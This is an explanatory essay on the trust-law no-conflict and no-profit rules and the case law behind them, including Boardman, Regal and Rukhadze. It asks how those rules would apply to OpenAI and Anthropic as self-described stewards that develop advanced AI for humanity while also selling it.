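# No-conflict and no-profit rules for AI stewards that also sell AI

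## Trustees, loyalty and AI companies that say they act for humanity

The no-conflict and no-profit rules are strict rules of trust law, which governs people who hold property for someone else. Under the no-conflict rule, a trustee may not act where personal interest conflicts, or may conflict, with duty. Under the no-profit rule, a trustee must hand over any profit made from the position unless authorized to keep it. English and American judges developed both rules for family property and charities. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now use language close to a trustee's when they say they develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. They also sell it, and their investors and staff gain when it sells well. Here, "steward" means a company or body that controls advanced AI on humanity's behalf, or claims to, whether or not a court would call it a trustee.

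### What a trust is

Suppose a grandmother wants to spend $200,000 on her ten-year-old grandson's education but doesn't want to give him the money directly. She transfers it to a neighbour, who agrees to manage it and spend it on his schooling. The grandmother is the settlor, the person who sets up the trust and funds it. The neighbour is the trustee, the money is the trust property, and the boy is the beneficiary. The trust splits ownership between the neighbour, who has legal title and can therefore instruct the bank, and the grandson, who has a right to benefit from the money that a court will enforce against the neighbour.

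Some trusts have no beneficiary of this kind. In a purpose trust, the trustee holds property for an aim, such as the relief of poverty or the upkeep of a grave. If the aim is charitable, no particular person can claim the money, so a public official enforces the trust (in the United States, usually a state's attorney general). Courts were long reluctant to uphold purpose trusts that were not charitable, because there was no beneficiary to sue a lazy or dishonest trustee. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has a statute that allows them, and the wealth manager Northern Trust calls the statute modern and widely used.

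### Loyalty and care

A trustee is a fiduciary, meaning someone who holds power over another's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit or for a set purpose. Company directors, lawyers and guardians are also fiduciaries, though the law holds some of them to stricter duties than others.

Fiduciaries owe a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which are easy to confuse. The duty of loyalty determines whose interests a fiduciary's power must serve. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, a trustee must act "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". The Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty* uses the same words. *Breach of Trust*, a plain-language guide to the Code, explains that the duty of care requires a trustee to manage the property with the skill and attention of an ordinarily prudent person.

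The neighbour can fail in loyalty without failing in care, or the reverse. If she lends the boy's money to her own café, she has a loyalty problem, even if the interest rate is fair and the café repays in full. Putting all of it into a single stock on a stranger's tip would be careless, even though she stood to gain nothing.

Much of the public argument about AI companies is about care, meaning how well they test a model and how securely they store it. Loyalty is a separate concern, because a company might test a model thoroughly and still choose its release date to suit a share sale.

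### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, provides that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate also makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any private person. On the form, OpenAI described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's later tax filings and found that those words lasted until 2024.

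The OpenAI Charter, which sets out the principles by which the company pursues its mission, says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It then acknowledges that the work will need "substantial resources" and promises that the company will work diligently to "minimize conflicts of interest" among staff and stakeholders that could get in the way of benefit for everyone. Calling the duty "primary" leaves room for other duties, and a promise to minimise conflicts is weaker than a trustee's obligation to avoid them unless someone with the power to authorise them has done so.

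The Charter is still formally in use. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles for carrying out the mission. Six months later, chief executive Sam Altman set out five principles "that guide our work" in *Our principles* (2026). He kept the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, but mentioned neither a fiduciary duty nor conflicts of interest.

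Anthropic's wording is more guarded than that of OpenAI's Charter, which readers could fairly take to put humanity first. The purpose stated in Anthropic's certificate is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company repeats this on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In the same passage, it tells investors that it must balance that purpose against their financial interests.

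### Trustee, public benefit corporation or moral trustee

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, comes closest to a legal trusteeship for everyone. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, its directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Critics read California law as going further. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation relies on a 1967 decision of the state's supreme court to argue that a charity holds everything it owns in charitable trust.

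These duties are real, but almost nobody can enforce them. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) points out that donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to make a charity keep to its purpose; that job falls mainly to attorneys general. The duties also cover only the charity's money, shares and powers of control, not advanced AI itself, which nobody has placed in trust.

Anthropic has trustees in the literal sense. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and Anthropic gives it the same purpose as the company's own. The trustees must therefore ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" stockholders' returns with the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. This is narrower than a trust for humanity because the trustees must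 also protect investors' interests.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a form of for-profit company, and so is OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code, *Duties of directors* (2024), requires directors to run a PBC in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

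Balancing interests is different from acting as a trustee. The neighbour may not weigh her café's needs against the boy's school fees, whereas a PBC director who gave no weight to shareholders' returns would arguably be breaking the statute. The public benefit's intended recipients also gain no legal claim from it, because subsection (b) of the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018) rules out any duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the stated benefit. Anthropic acknowledges in its own account of the form that the public cannot hold directors to considering its interests, although they may lawfully do so.

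No Delaware court ruled on what the balancing duty demands until July 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Stockholders had complained about directors' conduct in the sale of a PBC. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available, under a rule named after the 1986 Revlon case. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) that this rule of conduct does not bind PBC directors, because a single-minded pursuit of price conflicts with balancing.

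The judge left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than everyday business decisions, because the stockholders had not overcome a statutory safe harbour. Under that safe harbour, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a balancing decision satisfies the director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". PBC directors are therefore clearly allowed to take less money for the sake of the public, but how much weight the public must get is still largely up to them. The requirement that the decision be disinterested retains a trace of the trustee's duty of loyalty.

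OpenAI Group has one exception to balancing: on questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Both attorneys general secured this term in 2025. The directors' position on these questions looks much more like a trustee's, so it matters a great deal whether a question is classed as safety or commercial.

A company may also be a steward in a moral sense, because it has asked people to trust it and ought to behave accordingly. The Charter's sentence about humanity is mainly a claim of this kind. Latsonas doubts that such a broad duty can constrain or bind anyone. As a matter of law that is probably right, because calling oneself a fiduciary in a mission statement does not create a trust over identifiable property. The claim still gives critics a standard for judging OpenAI, and OpenAI chose that standard itself. Altman said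 in a 2017 interview, quoted by Latsonas, that OpenAI never wanted to be "making decisions to benefit shareholders".

Public promises can also acquire legal force through the agreements with the attorneys general or through consumer law. Two suits against OpenAI rely on unfair-competition law, and neither depends on anyone being a trustee. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, also relies on the state's nuisance statutes. In the other suit, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic and others to freeze frontier AI development. No court had ruled on it when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the next day.

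### No court has made an AI company trustee for humanity

As of early December 2026, no court has held that an AI company is a trustee for humanity. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI came nearest. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, claimed that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the venture commercial. OpenAI's side replied that his gifts had no conditions attached, so he had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

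On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the existence of a trust. Even a win would have established only that particular gifts to a particular charity came with binding purposes, which is modest compared with what the Charter says. Musk was asking for the money to go to OpenAI's own nonprofit.

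### Who would owe the duty

"OpenAI" and "Anthropic" are shorthand for several legal entities and a few thousand people, and whether one is loyal depends on which entity or person is meant.

A corporation can be a trustee, and banks routinely act as trustees, but Anthropic owns its models as a commercial business. OpenAI's position is more awkward because its business grew out of a charity whose property was supposed to stay dedicated to charitable purposes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its 2025 reorganisation and decided not to object, subject to conditions.

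Directors' duties depend on which board they are serving, and most of OpenAI's directors serve on two. When the reorganisation closed, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. These directors owe loyalty to a charitable mission when they act for the Foundation, but must balance several interests, including shareholders' returns, when they act for the Group. The agreement with the California Attorney General requires yearly training to teach them that they owe their duties "to the mission, not to private or other interests". Except on safety and security, that wording is hard to reconcile with the balancing required by section 365(a).

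The language of trusteeship best fits the controlling body above each company, which is the Foundation at OpenAI and the LTBT at Anthropic. The Foundation's directors are responsible for a charity, and the LTBT's members have the title of trustee and own no shares in the company they help govern.

Employees ordinarily owe their legal duty of loyalty to their employer, so an engineer does not betray anyone the law recognises as her beneficiary merely by holding the company's stock. But the Charter's promise about conflicts mentions employees, who make many of the judgements on which a safe release depends.

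### When the trust property is also the product

The grandson's trustee can keep her café separate from the trust, because the café has its own bank account and she can leave the boy's money alone. An AI steward can't separate its duty from its business in this way, because the model that may help or harm humanity is also the product it sells. An extra month of testing delays the new model's revenue by a month, and withholding a dangerous capability may send customers to a rival. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and keeping that promise would directly affect OpenAI's own share price.

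Anthropic argues that its commercial interests and humanity's interests usually align, because commercial success pays for the frontier models that its safety research needs. It expects them to conflict in extreme cases, where being first to market competes with checking carefully for catastrophic risk. Anthropic may well be right about how often they conflict, but a trust lawyer would see a problem even when they align, because an outsider cannot easily tell which interest led to a profitable decision.

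A charity that owns shares in an AI company can still have a conflict of interest. When the 2025 reorganisation closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises far enough. OpenAI says this aligns incentives, but it also means the Foundation stands to lose money if its safety committee halts a release.

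## What the no-conflict and no-profit rules forbid

OpenAI's argument that shares align the Foundation's incentives with its mission is familiar in trust law, where fiduciaries who made money alongside their beneficiaries have often argued that everybody gained. In *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* and *Boardman v Phipps*, two of the cases that define the no-profit rule, the fiduciaries had to hand over their profits even though everybody had gained.

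### The no-conflict rule

The usual statement of this rule comes from *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie Brothers*, an 1854 House of Lords case. A railway company had agreed to buy iron chairs (the brackets that hold rails in place) from a firm in which the company's chairman was a partner. He ought to have pushed the price down for the company, but he stood to gain from a high price as a partner in the firm. Lord Cranworth held that nobody with fiduciary duties may enter into a deal in which he has "a personal interest conflicting or which possibly may conflict" with the interests he must protect. The firm could not enforce the contract. Lawyers still widely quote these words, as Wilde notes in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (2025).

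The railway did not have to show that it had overpaid. A judge can seldom tell afterwards how far a private interest affected someone's judgement, so the risk that it did is enough.

In *Boardman*, Lord Upjohn read the words "possibly may" to require "a real sensible possibility of conflict", and later courts have adopted his test. A conflict does not count if it could arise only in circumstances that no reasonable person would expect.

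Self-dealing is the clearest kind of conflict because the fiduciary is on both sides of the transaction. A trustee who buys a house from the trust must seek the highest price as seller but wants the lowest as buyer. The grandson's trustee is self-dealing if she lends his money to her own café. If she instead lends it to the café's main supplier, hoping for better terms on coffee, she is on only one side of the loan but still has a conflict.

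### The no-profit rule

Lord Briggs gave the leading modern statement of the no-profit rule in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025). A fiduciary must account to the beneficiary for any profit made from the relationship, unless the beneficiary has given fully informed consent to the fiduciary keeping it. To "account" for a profit means to disclose it and pay it over. A beneficiary who knew about the profit all along can still claim it if they never agreed to the fiduciary keeping it.

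The no-profit rule applies to profits that come from the fiduciary's position. In Lord Briggs's example, a director of a car company may bet on horses in his spare time and keep his winnings, but a director of a racing stable may not do the same if he bets using what he learned at work without the company's consent. The test, as he put it, is whether the profit owed its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or some other advantage that came with the position. The no-profit rule also covers profits from any activity that the no-conflict rule should have kept the fiduciary out of altogether.

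A director cannot escape the rule by resigning. In *Industrial Development Consultants v Cooley* (1972), a managing director tried and failed to win a contract for his company. He then resigned, falsely claiming to be ill, and took the contract himself. The court made him hand over everything he earned from it. A former director may compete with the old company and use the general expertise he gained there, but may not exploit a particular opportunity or confidential information that came to him through the job.

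### Breaking one rule without the other

Three brothers in Singapore were executors of an estate and also paid directors of three companies in which the estate owned a very small stake. They voted the estate's shares in favour of their own reappointment. They accepted that this broke the no-conflict rule, since not all the beneficiaries had consented. Their two sisters claimed the directors' pay, but the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected the claim in *UVJ v UVH* (2020). The majority shareholders would have reappointed the brothers however the estate voted, so the pay did not come from the misuse of its votes.

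In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because a child's promise to pay the rent would not be binding. The trustee then took a new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to transfer it to the child and pay over the profits he had made.

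Lord King, who did not accuse the trustee of fraud, conceded that it "may seem hard" that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but thought the consequences of allowing it "very obvious". Lord Leggatt, who also sat in *Rukhadze*, explained that a trustee who could take a lease that the landlord had refused to the child would have less reason to press the landlord on the child's behalf, and might even arrange the refusal.

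In Lord Leggatt's view, the trustee had no conflict by the time he took the lease, because he was no longer exercising any power on the child's behalf. On Wilde's reading, the trustee's duty to seek a renewal conflicted with his wish to have the lease. Lord King feared how trustees might behave while they are still negotiating, which gives Wilde's reading some support, but Lord King's order did not depend on proof that this trustee had negotiated badly.

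Judges are divided in the same way. Lord Upjohn regarded the no-profit rule as part of the no-conflict rule, whereas Lord Leggatt treated them as separate duties with a common purpose. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a Cambridge case note on *Rukhadze*, says Lord Leggatt's view better explains decisions such as *Boardman*, but that the choice is likely to matter only rarely because a fiduciary who profits from the position almost always has a conflict too. Treating the duties as separate does make *Cooley* easier to explain. Someone who has resigned no longer makes decisions for the company, and so has no conflict, but is still forbidden to take its opportunities.

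### Honest fiduciaries who had to pay

*Bray v Ford* (1896) was a libel case between two governors of Yorkshire College in Leeds. Ford also did paid legal work for the college, and Bray circulated a letter accusing him of taking the fees improperly. A jury awarded Ford £600, but the House of Lords ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly told the jurors that Ford was entitled to charge.

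Lord Herschell said that a fiduciary may not profit "unless otherwise expressly provided". He thought the rule was based on the danger that, "human nature being what it is", a fiduciary will be "swayed by interest rather than by duty", and he doubted that it rested on morality. On this view, a fiduciary can break the rule without acting dishonourably.

The directors in *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942) had an even better excuse. Their company owned a cinema and wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord required either personal guarantees from the directors or £5,000 of paid-up capital in the subsidiary. The directors would not give guarantees and concluded that the company could afford only £2,000. Four of them therefore bought 500 shares each at £1, and the company's solicitor and some outside investors bought the remaining 1,000.

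The venture succeeded, and the shares later sold at a profit of £2 16s 1d each. New owners also bought the company, and under their control it sued the former directors. The Court of Appeal sided with the directors because they had acted in good faith and the company could not have made the investment without them. The House of Lords disagreed and ordered the four to pay over their gains, about £1,400 each. The solicitor kept his because he had bought with the board's knowledge and consent.

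The judgment benefited the company's new owners, who had paid an agreed price and now recovered part of it. The directors could have protected themselves by asking the shareholders for approval. They seem to have controlled most of the votes, so approval would have been a formality. This makes the decision look harsh, but it also means they could easily have avoided the problem.

An American court reached a similar result between business partners in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928). Salmon managed a New York hotel on a twenty-year lease, and Meinhard supplied half the money in return for a share of the profits. Shortly before the lease ended, the owner of the site offered Salmon a new lease for a much larger redevelopment that included the hotel site. Salmon signed it through his own company without telling Meinhard.

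The New York Court of Appeals voted four to three to give Meinhard almost half of the new venture, leaving Salmon just enough shares to keep control. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held partners in a joint venture to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", the phrase behind the title of Latsonas's article on AI companies. He faulted Salmon for staying silent, which denied Meinhard any chance to compete for an opportunity that had come to Salmon because he was managing their venture. Cardozo did not find that Salmon had acted dishonestly. The dissenters thought the venture had been limited to one lease and was ending anyway.

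*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) is the hardest of these cases to accept. Tom Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority stake of 8,000 shares in a badly run textile company. While representing the trust, he learned that the company's assets were worth far more than its share price suggested. The trust had neither the money nor the legal power to buy more shares, and one of its active trustees said he would not consider buying more under any circumstances. Boardman and a beneficiary, Tom Phipps, therefore bought nearly all the other shares themselves, took control and sold off parts of the business. They made about £75,000, and the trust, which had risked nothing, made about £47,000.

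Another beneficiary sued for his share of their profit. The House of Lords found for him by three votes to two, although nobody doubted the pair's honesty. The majority held that Boardman and Phipps had used information and an opportunity they got while acting for the trust, without the trustees' informed consent. Two active trustees had agreed to the purchases, but a third had not. The dissenters, Lord Upjohn and Viscount Dilhorne, saw no realistic conflict because the trust was never going to buy the shares. Lord Leggatt later noted that the purchase had aligned Boardman's interests with the trust's, since both now wanted the company's value to rise.

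### What makes no difference, and what does

Lord Russell's speech in *Regal* contains the standard list of defences that fail. Liability does not depend on fraud or bad faith, or on whether the beneficiary lost or gained anything or could ever have received the profit. A fiduciary who put in his own money and took the risk is still liable. A trustee who buys trust property, even at a fair valuation, breaks the no-conflict rule, and the beneficiary can ask a court to undo the sale.

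Authorisation is a defence, whether it comes from the terms of the trust, a court or a beneficiary who knew the material facts. It must actually have been given. The mining director in *Gray v New Augarita Porcupine Mines* (1952) argued that his company would have settled on the same terms even if he had told it everything. Lord Radcliffe dismissed this as "an irrelevant speculation".

Critics of these decisions include the American scholar John Langbein, who attacked *Boardman* for discouraging trustees from creating value. Lord Leggatt has some sympathy with the critics and would give "serious consideration" to revisiting *Regal* and *Boardman* in a case where honest fiduciaries had benefited the beneficiary in a way that required them to invest their own money. *Accounting for Profits* calls it highly unlikely that the court would overrule either decision even in such a case.

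### Rukhadze and the profit that would have come anyway

Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a Georgian billionaire, died unexpectedly in February 2008. His estate included a television station, a steel plant and land on an island off Miami. He had often held assets through other people or companies, which made them hard to identify as his. Several parties, including the Georgian government, tried to take control of his assets. His family needed someone to find and defend the assets, and was willing to pay a large reward.

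Salford Capital Partners, an investment company run by Eugene Jaffe, began the work without a signed contract. Three people did most of it: Irakli Rukhadze (a Salford director until the end of 2009), Igor Alexeev and the solicitor Ben Marson. By 2010 the team was falling out with Jaffe. The trial judge's second judgment, Cockerill (2022), quotes a letter of April 2011 warning the team that anyone who made a private deal with the family would have to account for the profits.

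When the three resigned in May 2011, they had already planned to take over the work and disparage Jaffe to the family. They continued the recoveries and in October 2012 signed a contract through a new group of companies called Hunnewell. The contract gave them annual fees and a large payment once net recoveries passed $500 million, which happened in 2016. The family paid them in 2018, after another dispute.

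At a first trial in 2018, the judge found that the three owed fiduciary duties to Salford and an associated partnership, and had breached those duties by taking a business opportunity that Salford was still pursuing. She did not decide whether Salford would otherwise have won the contract. At the second trial, she found that the net profits were $179 million and let the defendants keep 25% for their work and skill.

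On appeal the defendants argued for the "but-for" test that courts use in claims for damages. Under that test, if a speeding driver would have hit the pedestrian even at a lawful speed, the speeding did not cause the injury. The defendants said they likewise owed nothing, because they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal, won the same contract and made the same money. Failing that, they said they should owe no more than half, because the judge had found that, without any breach, the two sides would most likely have agreed to split the profits equally.

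Seven judges heard the case because the defendants asked the court to depart from *Regal* and *Boardman*. All seven dismissed the appeal in March 2025, giving four different sets of reasons.

Lord Briggs, writing for a majority of four, considered the duty to account to be independent of any earlier breach. On his view, the profit belongs to the beneficiary from the moment the fiduciary receives it. Wilde illustrates this with a comparison from Lord Burrows, who disagreed with the majority on the point. He said that on the majority's view the money is like a debt, which the debtor owes regardless of what would otherwise have happened.

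Lord Briggs also relied on deterrence. The current rule requires a fiduciary to stay out of a conflicted activity unless the beneficiary agrees. Under the defendants' test, a fiduciary could go ahead and later try to prove that the money would have come anyway, on facts the fiduciary was likely to know better than the beneficiary. Few beneficiaries would risk an expensive lawsuit on those terms. Lord Briggs was not persuaded that damage to their reputation would deter fiduciaries if they could keep the profits.

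Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but thought "profit rule" a misnomer, since there is nothing wrong with making a profit. In his view, the duty is not to use the beneficiary's property, information or opportunities for oneself, and an account of profits is only a remedy for breaking it. He argued that the courts already apply a but-for test, and that the defendants failed it. He compared their profits with what they would have earned from the opportunity if they had resigned and left it alone, which was nothing.

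He also objected to the idea that the defendants owed the money as soon as they received it, because they could not have known how much to pay until the judge had worked out the amount at a six-week trial and exercised her discretion over the allowance. This is a good point against the majority's theory, but it does not help a fiduciary who wants to keep the money.

Lord Burrows likewise saw the account of profits as a remedy for a wrong, but he would not let fiduciaries rely on profits they might have made lawfully. He thought principle and policy justified *Regal* and *Boardman* on this point. Lady Rose thought any change should come from Parliament, which had put the directors' version of these rules into statute in 2006. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, she thought the defendants were really complaining about formal roles that people had taken on for tax or similar reasons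 and that did not match how they did business.

### Wilde's criticism

Wilde argues that the majority rejected the wrong argument. Someone who says he *could* have made the same money lawfully, by resigning earlier or asking permission, is not making a but-for argument in the ordinary sense. Wilde compares him to a man who bruises his partner in an assault and then says she would have consented to the bruise if asked. She had not consented, and the assault caused the bruise. Wilde agrees that this kind of defence should fail.

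The fallback argument rested instead on a finding about what probably would have happened. Wilde thinks the majority never considered it separately. Lord Leggatt did, and answered that if the defendants had resigned and left the opportunity alone, there would have been no profit-sharing agreement. Wilde replies that they could have negotiated one after resigning, since the breach was only in taking the opportunity without consent. They might also never have resigned. Either way, they arguably owed only half the profit, or about $89.5 million, with no further allowance.

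In an earlier case, *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), two sisters bought a hotel with a manager who hid from them that his £500,000 contribution was largely illusory and included a £369,000 commission from the seller. If he had told them, they would still have gone ahead, but would have given him a smaller share of the profit. The Court of Appeal took away his entire share. Lord Leggatt called that result "irrational", because the manager gained from his deceit only the extra share that the sisters lost.

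Wilde's complaint about uncertainty is persuasive. Lord Briggs required some causal link between position and profit, but he called this kind of causation "protean" and added that some cases need no causal analysis at all. That gives lawyers little guidance when the link is weak. Wilde is less convincing about the money. He says that losing half the profit would still have deterred the defendants, but by his own account they would have received only half if they had stayed loyal, so the breach would have cost them nothing except legal costs.

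Wilde acknowledges that all eleven judges who heard the case at its various stages preferred the 25% allowance. In *Rukhadze*, a message to fellow private-law scholars on the day of the judgment, the Oxford law professor Robert Stevens (2025) called the result "clearly right" and preferred Lord Briggs's analysis.

### From breach to payment

A beneficiary who discovers a conflicted transaction can first ask a court to undo it, which lawyers call rescission. The trust gets its house back and the trustee gets back the price. The beneficiary can also undo a deal with an outsider if the outsider knew of the conflict. Sometimes it is too late, as in *Murad*, where nobody could fully undo the hotel purchase and the sisters had to seek another remedy.

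An account of profits takes the fiduciary's gain. The court decides which receipts came from the position, then deducts the reasonable cost of earning them. In *Rukhadze* the claimants sought $263 million. The judge counted nearly all the fees and other benefits the family had paid, less expenses. She left out what the defendants had made by investing some of the money, including one investment worth $49.9 million that was still in dispute at the end of the trial. That left $179 million. She then subtracted the 25% allowance and awarded roughly $134 million plus interest.

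The table compares that order with the alternatives. All the figures are before interest and legal costs.

| Basis | Defendants pay | Defendants keep |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' main argument | $0 | $179 million |
| Equal split, which Wilde finds arguable | $89.5 million | $89.5 million |
| The court's order | $134.25 million | $44.75 million |
| Full account with no allowance | $179 million | $0 |

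The beneficiary may prefer a constructive trust, under which the court treats the fiduciary as holding a particular asset for the beneficiary. If a director invests a $1 million bribe in shares that are now worth $3 million, the company can claim the shares themselves. If the director goes bankrupt, the company also ranks ahead of his ordinary creditors. In *Boardman* the court declared a constructive trust over the shares that the two men bought.

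Compensation covers what the beneficiary lost, and here courts do ask what would have happened without the breach. The beneficiary has to choose between compensation and the fiduciary's profits. In *Rukhadze* the choice was fairly easy, because a claim for compensation would have raised the question of whether Salford would have won the contract, which the judge had left open.

The equitable allowance is the least predictable part of the calculation. In *Boardman* the judge promised a "liberal" allowance to two honest men whose skill had enriched the trust. The defendants in *Rukhadze* had resigned in bad faith and still received a quarter of the profit, for what the judge called their "exceptional deployment of time, effort and skill" and the risks they had taken. Lord Leggatt observed that the figure did not come from any calculation. Lord Burrows thought that someone who commits a deliberate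 or cynical breach should not ordinarily get an allowance. On that view, these defendants would probably have lost nearly $45 million. The Supreme Court could not settle the matter because the claimants could not get permission to appeal on it.

Lord Briggs thought the uncertainty was useful because a fiduciary who is sure to lose the profit, and can only hope for an allowance, has more reason to stay loyal. *Accounting for Profits* finds this unconvincing and calls the basis of the allowance "opaque". Neither an honest fiduciary in Boardman's position nor a dishonest one can know before doing the work how much of the gain a court will let them keep.

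## Which gains from selling AI the rules would reach

Nobody in *Boardman* disputed that the trust owned 8,000 shares in a textile company. With an AI company, a court would first have to decide whether the company holds anything for humanity and, if so, what.

### What the trust property would be

The obvious property to hold in trust is the model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. A company can copy weights, license them or keep them secret, so it could presumably put them in trust, as an author can with a copyright. No leading AI company has transferred its weights to a trustee or declared that it holds them for someone else.

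OpenAI's charitable origins complicate this. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk's lead lawyer argued that Altman and his colleagues treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after 2019, moving its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit business. When a trustee misuses trust property, the beneficiary can often claim whatever the trustee got in exchange for it, which lawyers call tracing. A trustee who wrongly sells the trust's painting and buys a car with the money may have to give up the car. Tracing a charity's 2018 research into a 2026 model would be far harder, because investors have since paid for enormous amounts of computing. The Foundation's 26% stake in the business is already charitable property, so it needs no tracing.

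The power to decide what to train and when to release it is a better fit than the weights. Nobody can sell this power separately from the company, so it is not property in the ordinary sense, but fiduciary law also covers powers. Directors owe their company loyalty because they control its factories, even though they do not own them. OpenAI's Charter also concerns control. As Latsonas explains, it commits the company to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all".

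The last gain the rules might reach is information gained in the role. An AI company may know months before anyone else that its next model can find flaws in banking software, or do the work of a listed company's main product. The judges in *Boardman* disagreed about whether information can be property. Lord Upjohn thought that in general it cannot. Lord Cohen agreed but still held Boardman liable, because Boardman had obtained the information while acting for the trust. The no-profit rule can therefore apply without any trust property, as long as there is a fiduciary.

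### The investors' money

Anthropic could reply that nobody gave it a model to look after. It paid its researchers and rented its computers with its own revenue and money from investors who expected a return. In November 2026 alone, it raised about $118 billion before fees by selling new shares, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

This is a serious objection. Suppose the grandson's trustee puts up a sign saying that she runs her café for the good of the town. Her neighbours may remind her of the sign when she raises her prices, but they have no claim on the takings, because she built the café with her own savings and the sign did not give them a share.

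Fiduciary duties can arise from a promise to act for someone else, even if no settlor hands over any property. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), Lord Justice Millett described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence. A solicitor who only gives advice fits that description. The duty can also cover things the beneficiary never owned. The directors in *Regal* paid for their shares with their own money and still had to surrender the profit.

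Delaware's best-known case on the point is *Guth v Loft* (1939). Charles Guth was president of Loft, a company that made sweets and ran soda fountains. In 1931 he took an opportunity to acquire the Pepsi-Cola business, whose previous owner had gone bankrupt. He built it up with Loft's money, staff and premises, but he and his family's company kept the shares. The Delaware Supreme Court made them hand the shares to Loft, even though Loft had never owned Pepsi.

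Guth had used Loft's resources, however, and what humanity has contributed to an AI company is less clear. *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026) lists tax exemptions, donations and the credibility that came with a public mission as contributions to OpenAI. Anthropic has never been a charity, so only the credibility applies to it. Some researchers and customers may well have chosen Anthropic for its stated purpose, but that is a weak basis for claiming its profits.

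The undertaking itself is also doubtful. In *Alberta v Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada set out what a claimant must show when the relationship is not an established fiduciary one. The supposed fiduciary must have undertaken to act in the claimant's best interests. The claimant must belong to a defined class of people vulnerable to the fiduciary's control, and must have a legal or substantial practical interest that the fiduciary could harm.

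People have a practical interest in not being harmed by AI, and almost none of them have any say over its release. But "humanity" is an odd defined class because it includes everyone. OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" comes fairly close to the required undertaking, but Anthropic's promise to balance the public's interests against its investors' does not, because the company has told both groups that their interests count. The Canadian decision does not bind American courts, but an American judge would probably have the same concerns.

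The rules could apply to the companies even without a settlor, but their critics would have to prove that the companies made a promise.

### Sorting the gains

Suppose a court accepted that promise and treated an AI company and its directors as fiduciaries for humanity, and that nobody had authorised them to profit. The table shows which of the two rules would then apply to each kind of gain.

| Gain | Which rule applies |
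|---|---|
| Revenue spent on the mission | No-conflict only |
| Surplus paid to shareholders | Both |
| Rising share price | No-conflict for decision-makers who own shares, and no-profit if they got the shares through their position; neither for outside investors |
| Early internal use of unreleased models | Both, unless the use serves the mission |
| Trading or investing on inside knowledge | Both |
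| Deals with suppliers that are also shareholders | Usually neither, unless a decision-maker has a stake in the supplier |
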